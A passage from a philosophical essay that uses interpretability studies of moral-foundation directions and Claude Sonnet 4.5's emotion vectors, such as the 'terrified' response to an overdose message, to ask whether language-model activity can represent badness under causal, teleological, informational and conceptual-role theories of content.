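Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, combined the first and third methods with a simpler alternative to training a classifier. They relied on a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these "foundations", they assembled about 200 short scenarios. They then calculated a direction by subtraction:

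direction for care = average activity on the care scenarios − average activity on comparison scenarios

Some of the comparison scenarios described breaches of mere convention. Someone who wears pyjamas to a wedding breaks a convention but, on most views, wrongs nobody. A direction that separates cruelty from such cases is responding to more than descriptions of people breaking rules.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison text at the best layer. The separation was small in the weakest cases. The researchers report only that a random labelled post had more than a 55 per cent chance of scoring above a random comparison text, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

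They also looked for finer features with sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they collected the passages from 50,000 web documents that activated it most, had another language model describe them, and had people check the descriptions. In one model, some of the features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Both are natural properties that ground badness. A non-naturalist could say that the broader direction for care represents the badness they share. But the researchers had themselves grouped the scenarios under "care" before they looked for that direction.

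In 68 of 70 cases across 14 models and five moral foundations, steering changed answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the strength of the steering.

### The "terrified" vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To find the direction for an emotion, which they call its vector, they averaged the model's activity on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed the main patterns of variation that also occur in neutral text. They think some confounds probably remain.

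The vectors differ most along a scale from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, a vector's position on this scale correlated with how pleasant people considered the emotion (r = 0.81), so the scale resembles valence. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the emotion words alone might show a similar pattern, and they stress that it does not imply the model feels anything.

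One of their tests is especially useful for questions about content. A user writes that she has just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol), that her pain is gone and that she feels great, and she asks for help getting more. The researchers compared two versions of this message that differ in a single digit. The dose is 1,000 milligrams in one, which is safe, and 8,000 in the other, which could kill her. In early layers, the activity of the vector for "terrified" did not clearly differ between the two versions. In later layers, it was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the reply began.

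The user expresses no fear, and the wording is otherwise identical, so the vector is not just responding to frightened language or to her mood. It might represent that she is in danger, or that something bad is happening to her. But it might also represent that someone is frightened, or have the directive content "Sound alarmed!".

### How far to trust the labels

Sofroniew and colleagues also give an example of a label that failed. They trained a classifier to detect which of 15 emotions a speaker had, even if the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. On examples it had not seen, it was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. These figures did not reveal the problem, but when they ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion.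 They suspect it had learned quirks of the training examples.

Readings also depend on the tool used. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method for reading out concepts from intermediate layers by averaging over many positions in a text. Some positions contributed mostly noise, and a version that mostly discards them was more reliable.

A newer method labels activity by translating it into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewards descriptions that make reconstruction possible, whether or not they are true, so the researchers check their accuracy by other means. Even a perfect translation would not replace a theory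 of content, because its words, like any label, get their meaning from English speakers.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now prioritises research likely to affect safety within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate network activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey is judging how well they detect unwanted behaviour in general, not assessing labels for harm or emotion, but those labels rest on similar evidence, and it is reasonable to treat "terrified" as a well-supported hypothesis about what accompanies the vector's activity.

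### Whether the activity is about anything outside the text

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has processed sentences about people who took too much Tylenol but has never met such a person, so perhaps its activity represents only sentences. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) discusses this worry using an example from Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of shapes leads only to other strings of shapes, so it seems that she could never find out what any of them refers to.

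One reply is that the network's activity has the same structure as the world. For example, experiments show that language models arrange colour words much as colours are arranged by similarity. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this is enough, because it is trivial to find some mapping between any two sets of things, as Putnam's reinterpretation of "eating meat" also illustrates. They think a state needs a causally produced correlation with what it represents and a history of selection or learning that gives it a function.

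Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have internal states that carry information about the world and have the function of doing so. People write about the world because they interact with it, so patterns in their writing carry information about it. Many models are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. A feature might then acquire the function of carrying information about doses, for example, because replies that got doses right earned better ratings. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models can achieve this in limited domains even without human feedback.

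Their account works better for doses than for value. A rater can look up a safe dose, so her rating depends on facts about the drug. But when she rates a reply as cruel or unfair, her rating depends on her moral opinions. Badness may have influenced those opinions if it has effects, but if it is inert, feedback can connect the network only with her opinions and the ordinary facts she responds to.

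Yu and colleagues' results also limit what feedback can explain, since the moral directions were already present in models trained only to predict text. Later training strengthened the direction for care in one model and weakened all five directions in another, but did not create them. Any function a feature has before anyone has rated a reply comes from predicting text.

Harding proposes that a pattern of activity in a language-processing system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, and objects that tying content to particular tasks makes claims about representation less general. Neither Harding's criteria nor this revision helps to single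 out value. Researchers choose which property to test, and a pattern that carries information about badness carries the same information about any natural property that necessarily accompanies badness. The system also uses both pieces of information to perform the same tasks.

### The vector under each theory

To compare the theories, suppose the badness in question is what makes the overdose bad *for the user*. On the natural view, which Cutter and Tye hold, this is just harmfulness, or aptness to harm her. On the non-natural view, it is a further, inert property that necessarily accompanies harmfulness. The table gives the content of the "terrified" vector on each view.

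| Theory | What it needs to know | Do the experiments supply it? | If badness is harmfulness | If badness is non-natural and inert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal | What tends to activate the vector | Largely | A disjunction that includes badness | The same disjunction, without badness |
| Teleological | What training kept the vector for | No | Fear, or badness | Fear, or harmfulness |
| Dretske | What the activity makes certain | Only about the text | A fact about the text | A fact about the text |
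| Shea | Which correlation explains success at a task | In part | Probably badness | Probably harmfulness |
| Imperative or descriptive principles | Whether the activity is closer to input or output, and which it is more informative about | In part | A directive, perhaps with a description of badness | A directive, perhaps with a description of harmfulness |
| Conceptual role | How the activity affects preference and inference | In part, mostly for other vectors | Badness, if the role is complete | Badness or harmfulness, with nothing to decide |
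| Werner | What justifies the network's beliefs, if it has any | No | Badness, if its sources are reliable about harm | Badness, if people have reliable insight into it |

On the **simple causal theory**, the vector represents whatever tends to activate it. Messages about dangerous doses do, and so do the stories about terrified characters that Sofroniew and colleagues used to construct it. The vector therefore represents both, and does not misrepresent anything when a ghost story activates it. The immediate causes are also all sentences, since nobody in the experiment had taken any Tylenol. In ordinary use, real overdoses lead people to write such messages, so harm is sometimes an earlier cause. Badness is therefore sometimes among the causes if it is harmfulness, but never if it is causally inert.

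**Teleological theories** can treat training as the selecting process, because training keeps the connections that improve the network's performance. Different stages of training then suggest different contents. Sofroniew and colleagues say that representing characters' emotions probably helps a model while it is learning to predict text, since a desperate character will make different choices from a calm one. On Millikan's kind of theory, the vector would then represent that someone is frightened, which is a psychological fact, not an evaluative one. Later, while the model is learning to answer users, the vector may be useful because some users are in danger. The researchers assessed how this later training affected the vectors' activity, but that does not show which successes led training to keep them. If the relevant successes involved danger, the content is harmfulness and not inert badness,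 which never made a prediction more accurate or a reply more helpful.

**Dretske** requires certainty. The network computes the vector's activity from the text, so a given level of activity guarantees that the text is one of those that produce it. The activity guarantees nothing about the user, who may be joking. If every user told the truth and the vector was active only when a user was at risk of harm, badness would be a candidate for its content on the natural view. On the non-natural view, the information that something is harmful and the information that it is bad would each be nested in the other, and Dretske's rule would exclude both as content.

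On **Shea's theory**, a vector's content depends on which of its correlations explains how the network succeeds at a task, such as giving users safe advice. The Tylenol messages are a useful test because a cheerful report of an overdose describes danger without alarming language. Researchers could suppress the vector and see whether the model stops warning the user. If it did, and if training had established such warnings because they protected people, the vector's correlation with danger would help to explain the model's success, while its correlation with frightened words would not. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments show that emotion vectors affect what the model does, but on Shea's theory the content also depends on why training established that behaviour. On the non-natural view, value is causally inert and could not be part of the explanation, so the content would be harmfulness.

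The **two principles for telling commands from descriptions** are easier to apply, because the study reports where the activity occurs and what it predicts. The researchers describe the emotion vectors in early-middle layers as "sensory" and those in middle-late layers as "action" representations. They usually measure the vectors about two thirds of the way through the network, closer to the output, which favours a command under the Processing Stage Principle. The vectors' activity just before a reply also predicts their activity during the reply (r = 0.87) better than their activity at the end of the user's message does (r = 0.59). But these figures come from eight conversations, and they relate the vectors' activity to their later activity, not to what the reply says.

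The Informational Asymmetry Principle also requires a comparison with information about the world, which the study does not provide. In the simplest case, the two Tylenol messages are equally likely, the vector's activity always differs between them, and the model replies with alarm if and only if the dose is dangerous. The activity then carries one bit about the dose and one bit about the reply, so the two amounts are equal, as they were in the pleasant bath example.

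There is also reason to be cautious about applying the Processing Stage Principle to language models. A state just before a muscle moves is plausibly an instruction to move it. But a language model's output is often a description, such as the warning that 8,000 milligrams can damage the liver, and the state just before it might be the last step in working out what is true.

On a **conceptual role theory** like Wedgwood's, a concept of badness has to guide preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence of this. They gave the model pairs chosen from 64 activities, asked which it would prefer, and used its answers to calculate a chess-style rating for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model processed an activity lowered that activity's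 score by an average of 303 points, and adding the "blissful" vector raised it by 212. This is at least similar to judging one thing worse and therefore preferring another.

But a concept also has to work in negations and conditionals. Someone who thinks that a dose is *not* dangerous still uses the concept of danger. In early layers, the emotion vectors are active whether a user says she feels an emotion or says she does not. By late layers, their activity falls to nearly zero when she says she does not feel it. The late activity therefore seems more like an assertion or a reaction than a concept, and the early activity may be a response to the emotion word alone.

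Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that structure alone may be enough for a network to grasp "and" and "or". This should encourage anyone who follows Wedgwood in modelling moral terms on "or". However, Wedgwood's rule ends in a preference that can be correct or incorrect, and choosing option A over option B in a test may not be a preference of that kind. Even if it is, Suikkanen's objection applies. Harmfulness accompanies non-natural badness in every possible case, so a term's role cannot determine which of the two it refers to.

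**Werner's theory** is the hardest to apply, because it starts with justified beliefs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately make no claim that language models know or understand anything. If we grant the model beliefs about overdoses, their justification must come largely from what people have written, much as the justification for a student's mathematical beliefs may come from a teacher. What the model's beliefs are about then depends on how the original writers justified theirs. If some writers had reliable insight into non-natural badness, the model could inherit thoughts about it by testimony, with no causal link to badness. We couldn't find out whether this has happened by experimenting on the model, because it depends on whether the writers had that insight.

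### What an experiment can hold fixed

Researchers can do much to rule out superficial explanations. Suppose we suspect that a feature labelled "wrongdoing" responds only to violent vocabulary. We can test it on a brutal description of a beating, a mild description of a forged signature, a lively report of a boxing match and a thank-you letter. If the feature is active on the beating and the forgery but not on the other two, it is not simply tracking violent words. The test works because violent vocabulary and wrongness can each occur without the other. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* took a similar precaution by removing all emotion words from its input texts. The single digit in the Tylenol messages and the breaches of convention in the study by Yu and colleagues serve the same purpose.

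We cannot test in this way whether a feature responds to wrongness or to its full grounds. We would need two acts that share all their grounds although only one is wrong, and there are no such acts, because wrongness supervenes on ordinary facts. Suppose a woman tells the same lie at a poker table and in a police interview, and the feature is active only for the interview. The feature then does not respond to lying as such, but it might respond to lying outside a game, and the setting is one of the ordinary facts that determine whether the lie is wrong. Further tests with white lies, lies to a kidnapper and lies in plays could each rule out an incomplete set of grounds as what the feature responds to, but none could rule out the complete set.

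Describing impossible cases in text does not get round this. Suppose we told the model about two thefts that were alike in every ordinary respect, and added that one was wrong and the other was not. If the feature responded differently to them, it would be responding to the word "wrong", since we would have changed what the text claims about the value of the thefts without changing their value.

Steering does not show what a feature represents either, because it tests only the feature's effects. If someone pushes the needle of a car's fuel gauge down to "empty" and the driver stops for petrol, this shows that she relies on the gauge, but not that the needle represents the level of petrol. She would also have stopped if the needle had been wired to the oil tank by mistake. On theories that give weight to how a system uses its states, such as Shea's, a feature's effects help determine its content,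 but only together with what normally activates it. In a steering experiment the researcher activates the feature herself, so the experiment does not show what normally activates it.

Another rival to wrongness is *being something that people condemn*. It deserves more attention than it gets, since people supplied or checked the labels in the study by Yu and colleagues, and the models learned from human writing. Supervenience does not prevent us from testing this rival, because people sometimes condemn acts that are not wrong. McGrath's Alice condemned her neighbours' relationship before she got to know them, and others shared her view. If a feature stayed inactive on acts that most writers condemned without good reason, it would not be tracking their opinions. But to choose those acts, a researcher must already know which condemned acts are not wrong. A researcher who shared Alice's original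 view would conclude that the inactive feature had failed to detect a wrong act.
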